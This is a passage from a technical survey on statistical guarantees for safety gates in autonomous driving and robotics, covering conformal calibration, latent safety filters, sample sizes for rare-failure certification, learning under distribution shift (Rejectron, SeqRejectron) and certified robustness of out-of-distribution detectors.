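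They then replaced the second system's score with random numbers. The missed warnings still met the bound, but the system raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of successful attempts.

Calibrating on too few hazards causes frequent false alarms, as a bad score does. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the ranks of $n$ hazards to keep its miss rate at or below $\delta$, its false alarm rate is at least $1-(n+1)\delta$. With 50 hazards and a target miss rate of 0.1%, this minimum is about 95%.

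Engineers can apply both kinds of calibration to one gate. The acceptable cases set a maximum for the threshold, and the hazards set a minimum. If the minimum is below the maximum, any threshold between them meets both bounds. If the minimum is above the maximum, the score does not separate the two groups well enough, and the engineers must find a better score or relax one of the bounds.

The bound on false acceptances limits the probability of accepting a situation when it is a hazard, so it does not depend on how often hazards occur. Engineers can therefore stage floods on a test track instead of waiting for real ones. But the staged floods have to be exchangeable with real ones, which is a much stronger assumption than exchangeability for dry streets. The bound does not cover kinds of hazard missing from the calibration set.

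Even for the kinds of hazard included, the bound limits only the average false acceptance rate. If one hazard in ten is a fallen cable and the rest are floods, a gate that accepts 10% of cables and refuses every flood has a false acceptance rate of 1%. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) bounds the chance of approving an unsafe control policy for a continuous process, but its bound similarly covers only the labels that a set of test scenarios produces.

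Luo and colleagues also warn that failures can be correlated. A 1% chance of no warning fully describes the risk for a driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but a company with 1,000 vehicles in one flooded town might have no missed warnings on most days and hundreds on one day. In Luo and colleagues' driving data, the miss rate varied little between random test sets, but each set included only one trajectory per scene, so these tests could not measure what happens when many vehicles meet the same flood.

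### Frames and whole trajectories

A camera that records ten frames per second collects 999 frames in under two minutes. These frames are not exchangeable with a frame from tomorrow's journey, because they resemble each other far more than they resemble the new one.

Suppose 1,000 calibration frames come from ten drives, and each drive's 100 frames have nearly the same score. The 10th lowest score then belongs to the lowest-scoring drive. A new drive has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lower than all ten, so the gate refuses about 9% of new frames instead of 1%. The data contain ten independent cases, and a higher frame rate would not add any.

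The usual response is to calibrate on whole trajectories. Ward and colleagues smooth the unfamiliarity score over time and keep only its maximum for each trajectory. This requires the trajectories to be exchangeable, but not the frames within them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee that the chance of a false alarm at *any* point in a new successful trajectory is at most $\delta$.

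Seo and colleagues summarize each trajectory more loosely, using a high quantile of its uncertainty instead of the maximum, so that a few noisy readings do not determine the threshold. If they allowed 5% for both trajectories and steps, at least 95% of new familiar trajectories would have no more than 5% of their steps above the threshold. A trajectory of 1,000 steps could therefore contain 50 false refusals and still be within the limit.

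Luo and colleagues draw one trajectory at random from each driving scene. Methods like this reduce the amount of data. A half-hour drive recorded at ten frames per second contains 18,000 frames but counts as one case, so a 1% bound requires at least 99 drives.

Small calibration sets are therefore common in robotics, and the thresholds they produce are unreliable. Ward and colleagues had seven trajectories for calibration and seven for testing. With their best score, an average of 88% of the normal test trajectories passed, close to the intended 85%, but the standard deviation across random splits was 17 percentage points. With the smoothness measure, only 65% passed. They suspect the small number of trajectories explains such mismatches.

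The "+1" in the formula for $k$ also matters when the calibration set is small. If engineers want to refuse 10% of trajectories and choose a threshold that refuses 2 of their 20 calibration trajectories, a new trajectory has a 3 in 21 chance of refusal, or 14%. The conformal threshold lowers that chance to 2 in 21, just under 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected threshold and so describes its error level as approximate.

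Whole trajectories can also stop being exchangeable, for example when a sensor wears out or the season changes. The threshold may then need recalibrating while the system is in use.

### When safe and unsafe states share a latent

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calibrate a filter on hazards and then examine how many safe actions it refuses to meet the bound. The filter checks each action a planner proposes, using a latent, the compressed representation of the robot's sensor readings. A classifier scores how dangerous the action looks, and the threshold comes from held-out actions that ended in failure.

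Under their theorem, a new hazard gets through with probability at most $\delta$ if there are at least $1/\delta - 1$ calibration hazards exchangeable with it. A 2% limit therefore requires at least 49 calibration hazards. They had 598, each from a different recorded episode, and set the threshold at the 11th safest-looking one.

The theorem holds for any latent, but some latents force the filter to refuse many safe actions. If an encoder maps a street with a fallen cable and a clear street to the same latent, a filter that refuses to drive into the cable also refuses to drive down the clear street.

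Mootz and colleagues measure this problem from recorded data. A latent consists of continuous numbers, so two recordings almost never have exactly the same one. The researchers therefore group similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into 9 bins, which gives 900 cells. The **overlap** is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose there are only three cells:

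| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse cells B and C. Those cells contain 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. In general, such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, along with all the safe actions in it. Refusing only those cells therefore refuses the fewest safe actions possible.

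The minimum applies only to a filter that accepts no hazards. In the example, a filter that may accept one hazard in ten can keep cell B and refuse only 10% of the safe actions. The overlap is not a fixed property of a latent, because it also depends on the size of the cells. With small enough cells, every recording would have its own cell and the overlap would be zero. The overlap is still useful for comparing latents at the same resolution.

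Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball towards a goal. A block sits in a random place and is visible only in the camera images. An action is five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either straight away or while braking afterwards. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

The first design trains a classifier on the latent of an unchanged world model. The joint design adds the safety labels to the world model's own training. The separate design leaves the world model unchanged and trains another encoder on only the safety labels. All three filters have a limit of 2%.

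| | Unchanged world model | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder therefore removed most of the collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. It had more wall collisions than the other two designs, but those designs stopped the ball before it reached a goal or an obstacle in more than 60% of episodes.

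The row for block hazards matters most for certification. The filter on the unchanged world model met its 2% limit over all hazards but accepted 15% of those caused by the block. The model's latent contained practically no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter never distinguished the two scenes, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. A certificate that reported only the 2% would hide this, so certificates should give the acceptance rate for each known kind of hazard.

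The separate encoder scored best on overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. But the overlap poorly predicts how many safe actions a real filter refuses. On the unchanged world model, the overlap was about 96%, while the trained classifier refused only 30% of safe actions because it could distinguish between actions within a cell and was allowed to accept some hazards.

The choice of latent mattered more at stricter limits. At a limit of 0.2%, the filter refused 28% of safe actions with the separate encoder and 67% with the unchanged world model. At a limit of 20%, all three designs refused about 4%.

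These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration hazards came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's proposals for future work. A planner does not choose at random, so the filter may miss a larger share of its hazardous proposals. The limit also applies to each hazardous proposal separately, so the chance of a miss grows over a journey. If a planner makes 50 hazardous proposals and the filter accepts each with an independent probability of 2%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%.

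### Can testing certify one failure in a billion?

A false acceptance rate of 2% is far above the failure rates allowed in aviation. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical way to close this kind of gap for neural networks. A regulator would choose an acceptable failure probability and a set of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then sample disturbed inputs and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Their example is an automatic braking system with a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the figure aviation uses for critical functions such as flight control. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples this requires at 99% confidence.

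For $n$ independent trials with an observed failure rate of $\hat p$, the inequality gives a 99% upper bound on the true rate of

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}}$$

Even if no trial fails, the second term has to be at most $10^{-9}$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 10^{-18}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

If each trial either fails or succeeds, another calculation requires far fewer trials. If the true failure rate were $10^{-9}$ or more, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure would be at most $(1-10^{-9})^n$. This bound drops to 1% when $n$ is about $4.6 \times 10^9$. If one trial fails, reaching the same 1% level takes about $6.6 \times 10^9$ trials.

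Hoeffding's inequality needs 500 million times as many trials because it has to cover every possible failure rate, including rates near one half, where chance variation is largest. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative. For ordinary targets the difference is smaller but still large:

| Target rate | Conformal calibration, on average | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence | Hoeffding, 99% confidence |
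|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^9$ | $4.6 \times 10^9$ | $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ |

Luo and colleagues present the low sample requirement as a major advantage of conformal calibration, but they compare it with the requirement under Hoeffding's inequality. A failure-free test needs less than five times as many samples as conformal calibration, and its guarantee applies to the particular gate rather than to an average over calibration sets. However, the gate must make no mistakes on the sample, so its true error rate has to be well below the target.

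If a trial is one hour of driving, $4.6 \times 10^9$ trials would take 10,000 vehicles about 53 years of continuous driving, with no failures and no software changes. The number of trials Hoeffding's inequality requires would take one vehicle about 19,000 times the age of the universe. In a simulator that runs a million trials per second, the failure-free test takes 77 minutes and Hoeffding's takes 73,000 years. A computer can therefore certify a rate of one in a billion for a *simulated* distribution of inputs. The result applies to real roads only if the simulator produces dangerous situations as often as the roads do, to within about one in a billion, which simulation alone cannot establish.

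Levy and Perl's method is meant to avoid such sample sizes for individual images by assuming a shape for the distribution. It disturbs one image many times, records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary. It then uses that distribution to calculate how often the confidence would exceed a limit. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about 6 standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of 1,000 samples typically lies only about 3 above it, so the method has to extrapolate the rest. If one disturbance in a million triggered a separate kind of failure, 1,000 samples would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the true failure rate would be 1,000 times the certified rate.

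The published checks of the method are far too coarse to show whether it is accurate to $10^{-9}$. In a test with spelling errors in text, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44%, while an exact count gave 94.61%. That is good enough for many purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as $10^{-9}$. The method also applies Hoeffding's inequality to an average over many images, so it has the same sample-size problem. Even with a million images, the margin is 0.15%.

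The method estimates a failure probability per disturbed image, but the limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten images per second takes 36,000 in an hour. If failures were independent and any one were enough to cause an accident, the limit per image would be about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

Levy and Perl have not certified a real system, and they state that their certificate does not cover out-of-distribution inputs. They rely on a runtime monitor to detect when conditions leave the certified range and trigger a fallback. That monitor is a gate, so the whole certificate depends on the monitor's false acceptance rate, which their method does not bound.

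Testing can bound this rate only if the trials are hazards. Suppose the delivery vehicle meets a flooded street once in 10,000 hours. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, it would drive into a flood once in a million hours. Reducing that to once in a billion hours requires a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000. To show this with 99% confidence, the gate would have to refuse every one of about 460,000 independent floods, representative of those on real roads.

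## Can unlabelled data from the place of deployment strengthen the guarantee?

Unlabelled recordings from the place of deployment can strengthen the guarantee. They make it possible to bound how often a learned rule goes wrong there, however much the site differs from the training data. Samples of acceptable situations alone cannot provide such a bound. But the bound applies to the average error rate over the whole site, so it offers little protection against rare hazards. It also assumes that the right answer for each situation is the same at the site as in the training data.

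In this section, "out-of-domain" means outside the model scope, so a false acceptance is a situation that the gate accepts but the learned rule gets wrong. The theory counts false refusals only on the training distribution.

### Labels from one town, recordings from another

Suppose the delivery company wants to expand into a second town. It has situations from the first town labelled with the right answer, such as whether the vehicle could drive on safely, but only unlabelled recordings from the second. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) calls this setting PQ learning, where $P$ is the distribution of situations in the first town and $Q$ is the distribution in the second. The paper assumes nothing about how $P$ and $Q$ are related, so they may not overlap. But the same function $f$ must give the right answer $f(x)$ for a situation $x$ in both towns, and $f$ must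 belong to a known class of rules.

The learner produces a rule $h$ and a set $S$ of situations that the gate accepts. With high probability, they must satisfy

$$P_{x \sim Q}\big(h(x) \ne f(x) \text{ and } x \in S\big) \le \epsilon, \qquad P_{x \sim P}(x \notin S) \le \epsilon$$

The first condition limits wrong answers in the second town, and the second condition limits refusals in the first town. No method can also guarantee few refusals in the second town, because the gate may have to refuse everything there if the towns have nothing in common. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the refusal rate in the second town is at most the rate in the first plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. This distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

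The first condition bounds what Dario and colleagues call the residual hazard, but not the false acceptance rate. If floods are rare in the second town, a gate that accepts every flood can still meet the limit.

### How Rejectron decides what to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rules that fit the labelled data as well as $h$ does but give different answers in the second town:

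1. Fit a rule $h$ that gets every labelled example right.
2. Search the class for a rival rule $c$ that also gets every labelled example right, but disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the recordings, counting only those the gate still accepts.
3. Refuse every situation where $h$ and $c$ disagree, then return to step 2. Stop when no such rival exists.

Suppose again that the vehicle's suspension may resonate in one band of speeds. The class consists of all rules of the form "unsafe in one band, safe elsewhere", including the rule that every speed is safe. In the first town, the vehicle was safe at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h, so $h$ can be "safe at every speed".

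The company also has 20 unlabelled speeds from the second town. Three are between 10 and 20 km/h, three between 20 and 30, two between 30 and 40, and twelve between 41 and 49. With $\epsilon = 20\%$, a rival must disagree with $h$ on more than four of them.

A rival's unsafe band cannot contain any of the five labelled speeds, so it must fit between two of them or lie outside their range. Only the gap between 40 and 50 contains more than four recordings, so Rejectron finds the rule "unsafe from 41 to 49", refuses those speeds, and then stops. If the true unsafe band is in one of the remaining gaps, it contains at most three of the 20 speeds, or 15%.

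The recordings show only that a mistake at 45 km/h would affect many journeys. They contain no evidence that this speed is dangerous. A mistake at 15 km/h might be just as dangerous, but the gate accepts that speed because it is less common in the second town.

The general proof works the same way. The true rule $f$ gets every labelled example right, so it is a possible rival. If the recordings that $h$ gets wrong and the gate accepts made up more than a share $\epsilon$ of all the recordings, $f$ would qualify as a rival and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, these errors make up at most a share $\epsilon$, although nobody knows which recordings they are.

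The proof also bounds false refusals. Every rival agrees with $h$ on the labelled examples, so the gate refuses none of them. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the recordings, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. A refused region built from so few rules is unlikely to contain much of $P$ if it contains none of the labelled examples.

With $n$ labelled examples and $n$ recordings, both error rates shrink roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, so cutting both rates by a factor of 10 takes about 100 times as much data. For bands of speeds, $d$ is 2, and their theorem requires about 11 million independent examples of each kind to limit wrong answers to 1% with 95% confidence. If $d$ is one million, which is plausible for a neural network, it requires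 about 10 trillion.

A different objective can require much less data. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed cost $\alpha$ for a refusal. They choose the refusals that minimise the worst possible total over all rules that fit the labels. The expected cost per situation is then at most

$$\alpha\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\rm TV} + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

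If the penalty for a refusal is 0.05 and the distance between the towns is 0.1, about 12,000 examples of each kind bring this bound down to 1% for bands of speeds. But the bound holds only on average over possible data sets, and it does not separately limit refusals in the first town.

A simpler method can fail if it trains a classifier to tell the two towns apart and refuses whatever clearly comes from the second. Kalai and Kanade (2021) give an example in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. Every rule in the class is a straight line through the origin. The first town has two situations, at opposite points $u$ and $-u$, and the second town adds another opposite pair, $v$ and $-v$. The labels of the first pair do not determine the labels of the second, so the gate must refuse $v$ and $-v$. But a line through the origin always puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no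 rule in the class can separate one pair from the other. The learner can avoid this problem by first dividing the situations by $h$'s answer and then looking for differences between the towns within each half.

The simple method of telling old examples from new ones can still work well in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on eight lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on two sets, each half ordinary lower-case letters. The other half was capitals in the first set and, in the second, thousands of near-copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong. For suitable thresholds, the method refused few ordinary lower-case letters, and the classifier made few errors on the letters accepted from either set. A method that used no unlabelled data did well on the capitals but failed on the near-copies, because each one looks ordinary by itself and only their number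 is unusual.

### Accepting or refusing a whole site

The company could instead use the recordings to decide whether to operate in the second town at all. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) studies learners that make this decision, called TDS learners. The learner either refuses the whole site or accepts it and provides a rule with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ there. If the two sites have identical distributions, it must accept with high probability.

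One of their tests compares the average inputs at the two sites, then the averages of their squares, products of pairs, and so on up to some degree $k$. The learner refuses the new site if any of these averages differ noticeably. The test works for rules that always lie between two polynomials of degree $k$ whose average squared gap is small on the training distribution. When the averages match, the gap is also small at the new site, which limits how much the error can grow there.

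However, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) points out that earlier versions of these tests could refuse a site whose distance from the training distribution was far smaller than $\epsilon$. The paper's version tolerates a distance comparable to $\epsilon$. Even so, if a tenth of the second town is unfamiliar, a whole-site test may refuse the entire town, while Rejectron can refuse just the unfamiliar part.

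It is easy to turn a PQ learner into a whole-site test by counting how many of the site's recordings the gate refuses. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (May 2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the conversion also works in the other direction. If a whole-site learner accepts the second town, the gate can accept everything there. If it refuses, it has distinguished a batch of $m$ situations from the second town from a batch from the first. If we then replace the situations in the first town's batch one at a time with situations from the second town, at least one replacement must change the learner's chance of accepting by about $1/m$ or more. That difference gives a test that is slightly better than guessing at telling which town a single situation came from.

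The conversion uses such weak tests to divide the situations into groups and runs the whole-site learner again on each group. It ends with three kinds of group. The learner accepts some groups, and the gate accepts these too, using the learner's rule. Others consist almost entirely of situations from the second town, and the gate refuses them. The rest consist almost entirely of situations from the first town, so the gate can accept them with any answer and cause few errors in the second town.

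The equivalence also means that whole-site tests can be as hard to compute as PQ learning. If the training distribution can be anything, an efficient method for rules with a flat boundary would yield an efficient method for learning DNF formulas, a task that researchers widely believe to be intractable. A DNF formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "snow and darkness, or standing water". Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle for flat boundaries by letting the learner obtain the right answers for situations it selects, before it receives data from the new site. A test track or simulator might provide these answers.

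Another way to make the computation feasible is to assume a convenient training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Among situations where $h$ gives the same answer, its algorithm repeatedly looks for a polynomial whose average is much higher at the new site than in training, and refuses the situations where the polynomial is largest. For DNF formulas with $s$ conditions and $d$ yes-or-no inputs, this reduces the running time from about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to about $d^{\log^2 s}$, if every combination of inputs is equally likely in training. Driving data don't meet this assumption, since rain, wet roads and headlights tend to occur together.

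Chandrasekaran and colleagues also consider the case where no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose the best rule is wrong in 0.1% of situations in each town. If the gate may refuse a share $\eta$ of the first town's situations, the bound on wrong answers in the second is about $0.1\% + 0.2\%/\eta$, which is 20.1% when $\eta$ is 1% and 2.1% when $\eta$ is 10%. Some of this loss is unavoidable. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, no method can guarantee in such a case that the refusal rate in the first town and the wrong-answer rate in the second will both be below about 1.1%.

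### SeqRejectron: deciding when to stop during a journey

Rejectron treats situations separately, but a vehicle's actions affect which situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the method to whole journeys with an algorithm called SeqRejectron. The learner imitates an expert, such as a human driver. It has $m$ journeys from the training environment $M$, with the expert's states and actions, and $n$ journeys by the same expert in the new environment $N$, with states only, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands. The same action may have different effects in $M$ and $N$, for instance because the roads in $N$ are icy.

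The learner produces a selective policy, which consists of a policy $\pi$ that chooses actions and a rule that picks the time $\tau$ at which to stop. If a full journey has $H$ steps, the selective policy must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, it stops before the end of the journey with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Soundness:** in the new environment, its expected cost up to the stop exceeds the expert's by at most $\epsilon$, when the same stopping rule is applied to both. This excess is called the regret.

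The obvious method, running Rejectron separately at each of a journey's $H$ steps, needs about $H^2$ times as many journeys, or a million times as many for 1,000 steps. The error probabilities add up over the journey, so keeping the total below $\epsilon$ requires a limit about $H$ times smaller at each step, and the data requirement grows with the inverse square of that limit.

SeqRejectron avoids this factor. In the simplest version, each policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Until the learner's policy first disagrees with the expert, the two produce the same journeys with the same probabilities, even in an unmodelled environment. The vehicle therefore only has to stop before the *first* disagreement.

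The expert's actions in the new environment are unknown, so the algorithm considers every policy in its class that matches all the expert's recorded actions in the training environment. It picks one of them, $\pi_0$, to control the vehicle, and a few others as validators. The vehicle stops as soon as any validator would take a different action from $\pi_0$. Using all the matching policies as validators could make it stop almost everywhere, because the labelled data rarely determine what the expert would do in a new state.

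**A few validators are enough.** In a game between two players, a challenger picks one consistent policy and an opponent picks $K$ validators. The challenger wins on a recorded journey if its policy disagrees with $\pi_0$ earlier than every validator does. If the opponent knows the distribution from which the challenger draws its policy, it can draw the $K$ validators from the same distribution. The challenger's policy is then one of $K+1$ interchangeable draws, so its chance of being the earliest to disagree is at most $1/(K+1)$. Conformal calibration relies on the same argument about ranks.

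The opponent does not know the challenger's probabilities, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem, if it has a good reply to every known set of probabilities, there is a single random way of choosing validators that does just as well against every challenger. The expert is a consistent policy, so it is a possible challenger. With 99 validators, the vehicle would therefore stop too late on at most 1% of the recorded journeys, on average over the choice of validators. This bound does not depend on the length of the journeys, the number of states or the number of policies. To make a bad choice unlikely, SeqRejectron draws several sets of validators and uses them all.

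**How much data it needs.** For a class of $|\Pi|$ policies and a fixed maximum cost per journey, the number of journeys needed grows as $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$, ignoring smaller factors. This number does not depend on the journey length $H$ if the policy uses the same network at every step. If each step has its own network, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$.

The theorem's constants are large. For a class of only a million policies, it requires about 3.9 million journeys of each kind to limit early stops to 1% and regret to 3.5% of the maximum cost, with 95% confidence. For a network with a million one-byte weights, it requires about 1.6 trillion of each kind for the same limits.

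If policies choose actions at random, two of them may differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing. SeqRejectron then adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total for any validator exceeds a threshold. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many labelled journeys when policies are deterministic, but the bound can require 32 times as many when they are random. Goel and colleagues prove that the latter factor must be at least 8 in the worst case.

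They tested the random version on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The labelled data came from 30 landings without wind, and the unlabelled data from 30 landings with wind and a stronger initial push. With a suitable threshold, the system rarely handed over control in calm conditions and often did so in wind. But they replaced the validator game with a heuristic that chose three policies because they disagreed with $\pi_0$, so the theorem does not cover this result.

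### How far this reaches a planner

A deterministic planner turns a state into an action, so it is also a policy. SeqRejectron can catch a planner's error before the vehicle reaches a hazard, even if no recording shows that hazard. In the earlier example of the dry junction, an early gate missed the flooded underpass ahead. If the expert would avoid the underpass, the planner must choose a different action from the expert's at the junction before the vehicle can enter the underpass, and the validators are meant to catch that difference.

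However, the theorem requires $\pi_0$ to reproduce every recorded action of the expert, and few planners would, since even two good drivers brake at slightly different moments. Goel and colleagues extend the method to experts outside the policy class, but the bounds on stopping and regret then include a term of about $\sqrt{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the chance that even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at some point in a journey. If $\Delta$ is 1%, that term is about 10%. For a planner that chooses exact steering angles, $\Delta$ is probably close to 1, which makes the bound useless. The same problem arises if the new town's footage comes from drivers with different habits.

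The company must also collect expert journeys in the new town before its vehicles operate there. Public dashcam video is cheap, but software has to convert it into the states that the planner uses, and the theorem does not cover errors in that conversion. If the footage comes from a dry summer, the bound applies only to dry summers.

The vehicle may also stop too often in the new environment. The theorem limits how often it stops in the training environment, but in the new environment this limit rises with the distance between the two distributions of whole journeys. If 1% of the new town's streets are unfamiliar and a journey covers 100 independently chosen streets, about 63% of journeys include at least one unfamiliar street. The vehicle could stop on all of those journeys without violating the theorem.

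Soundness includes only the costs incurred before the vehicle stops, so a vehicle that stops on a railway crossing may have no regret. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert then takes over and the costs of the rest of the journey are included. This version limits how often, on average, the vehicle leaves the expert in a hopeless position, but it requires a human driver, or an equally good controller, who is ready to take over immediately.

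Rare hazards remain the biggest gap. Suppose one journey in 10,000 in the new town encounters a flood, and the company records 1,000 journeys. There is a 90% chance that none of the recordings includes a flood. In that case, nothing in the data leads the algorithm to choose validators that disagree with $\pi_0$ in floods, and the vehicle may drive into every flood it encounters. Its regret could still be within the limit, because floods this rare add at most 0.01% of the maximum cost.

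For the bound to exclude this, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.01% of the maximum cost. The data requirement grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so that would take at least 100 million journeys, multiplied by $\log|\Pi|$. The failure-free test described earlier needs 459 staged floods to show with 99% confidence that the false acceptance rate is at most 1%, but its result applies only to floods like the staged ones.

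## Does the guarantee survive inputs that are altered to look familiar?

The guarantees described so far do not cover altered inputs. If engineers can describe the alterations in numbers, another kind of proof can cover them by bounding the gate's score for every input within a stated distance of a given one. For image detectors, these distances are usually so small that a person would hardly see the change, and even then the guaranteed detection rates are poor.

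In this section, "out-of-domain" means outside the training distribution or, for language models, outside a chosen subject.

### Why an average is not enough

An image that someone has altered to get past the gate is not exchangeable with the calibration hazards, so the calibrated bound on false acceptances does not cover it. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) describes a classifier trained to have low confidence on unfamiliar images. It had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, an animal outside its ten classes. Its confidence became high after a change of at most 0.01 to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

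Testing with random noise can miss alterations that make an input look familiar. Suppose a score adds up a million pixel values, each multiplied by 0.001 or −0.001. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If every change pushes the score the same way, it moves by 10. Independent noise practically never does this, but a dirty lens or a failing sensor changes many pixels together, so it can accidentally move the score much further than independent noise would.

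A certified limit on false refusals can hold even when the detector misses almost all unfamiliar inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector with such a limit by moving unfamiliar examples towards familiar ones. When the examples were moved three-quarters of the way, the false refusal rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, and the share of unfamiliar examples detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. Examples moved that far may no longer be very unfamiliar, but detection had already fallen to 21.6% when they were moved a quarter of the way.

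### Bounding the score over a whole neighbourhood

A worst-case certificate starts from an input $z$ that the gate refuses and a distance $\epsilon$. Let $h$ be a familiarity score, with the gate accepting when $h \ge \tau$. Engineers compute a number $\bar h(z)$ that satisfies

$$\max_{\lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} h(z') \le \bar h(z)$$

where $\lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. If $\bar h(z) < \tau$, the gate refuses every input in the neighbourhood.

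Interval bound propagation computes $\bar h(z)$ by replacing each input value with an interval and carrying the intervals through the network. A neuron with weights $W$, offset $b$ and an increasing activation function $\sigma$ has the upper limit

$$\sigma\big(W_+\,\overline{x} + W_-\,\underline{x} + b\big)$$

Positive weights $W_+$ multiply the upper ends of the input intervals, and negative weights $W_-$ multiply the lower ends.

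Suppose the delivery vehicle's gate is a single neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1, the visibility of lane markings $m$ and the glossiness of the road $g$:

$$h = \max(0,\ 2m - g + 0.1)$$

The gate accepts if $h \ge 0.5$. A flooded street with $m = 0.3$ and $g = 0.6$ has a score of 0.1, so the gate refuses it. If $m$ and $g$ can each change by up to 0.1, $m$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and $g$ between 0.5 and 0.7. The highest possible score is then $2 \times 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4$, so the gate refuses every altered version. If they can each change by up to 0.2, the highest possible score is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7$, and the certificate fails. The certificate holds for changes below about 0.133.

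For one neuron this limit is exact. In deeper networks it can be too high, because the method ignores that neurons share inputs. If two neurons both output $m$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But with $m$ between 0.2 and 0.4, interval bound propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the bounds can be weak for ordinary networks but become tight if training minimises them.

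Another method uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the score can change per unit of distance. If an input's score is 0.4 below the threshold, the gate refuses every input closer to it than $0.4/L$. The example gate has $L = 3$ when distance means the largest change to either input, so this distance is again 0.133. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, notes that with a known constant, certification takes only as much computation as running the network once. However, ordinary training leaves the constant unknown, so designers must build networks with a known one.

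A known Lipschitz constant $L$ also protects against alterations of inputs that nobody has recorded. An alteration of size at most $\epsilon$ raises an input's score by at most $L\epsilon$, so if engineers raise the threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau + L\epsilon$, the gate refuses the altered version of any input that the original gate refuses. For changes of up to 0.1, the example gate's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and it then wrongly refuses every familiar street that scores between the two. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also bases the detection of altered inputs on a Lipschitz certificate. The stricter threshold gives no bound for floods that the original gate would have accepted unaltered.

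### Certified detectors for images

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers to keep the upper bound on their confidence low around unfamiliar images. Their measure of success, a guaranteed version of the usual detection score, is the chance that a classifier's confidence on a random familiar image exceeds the upper bound on its confidence around a random unfamiliar one.

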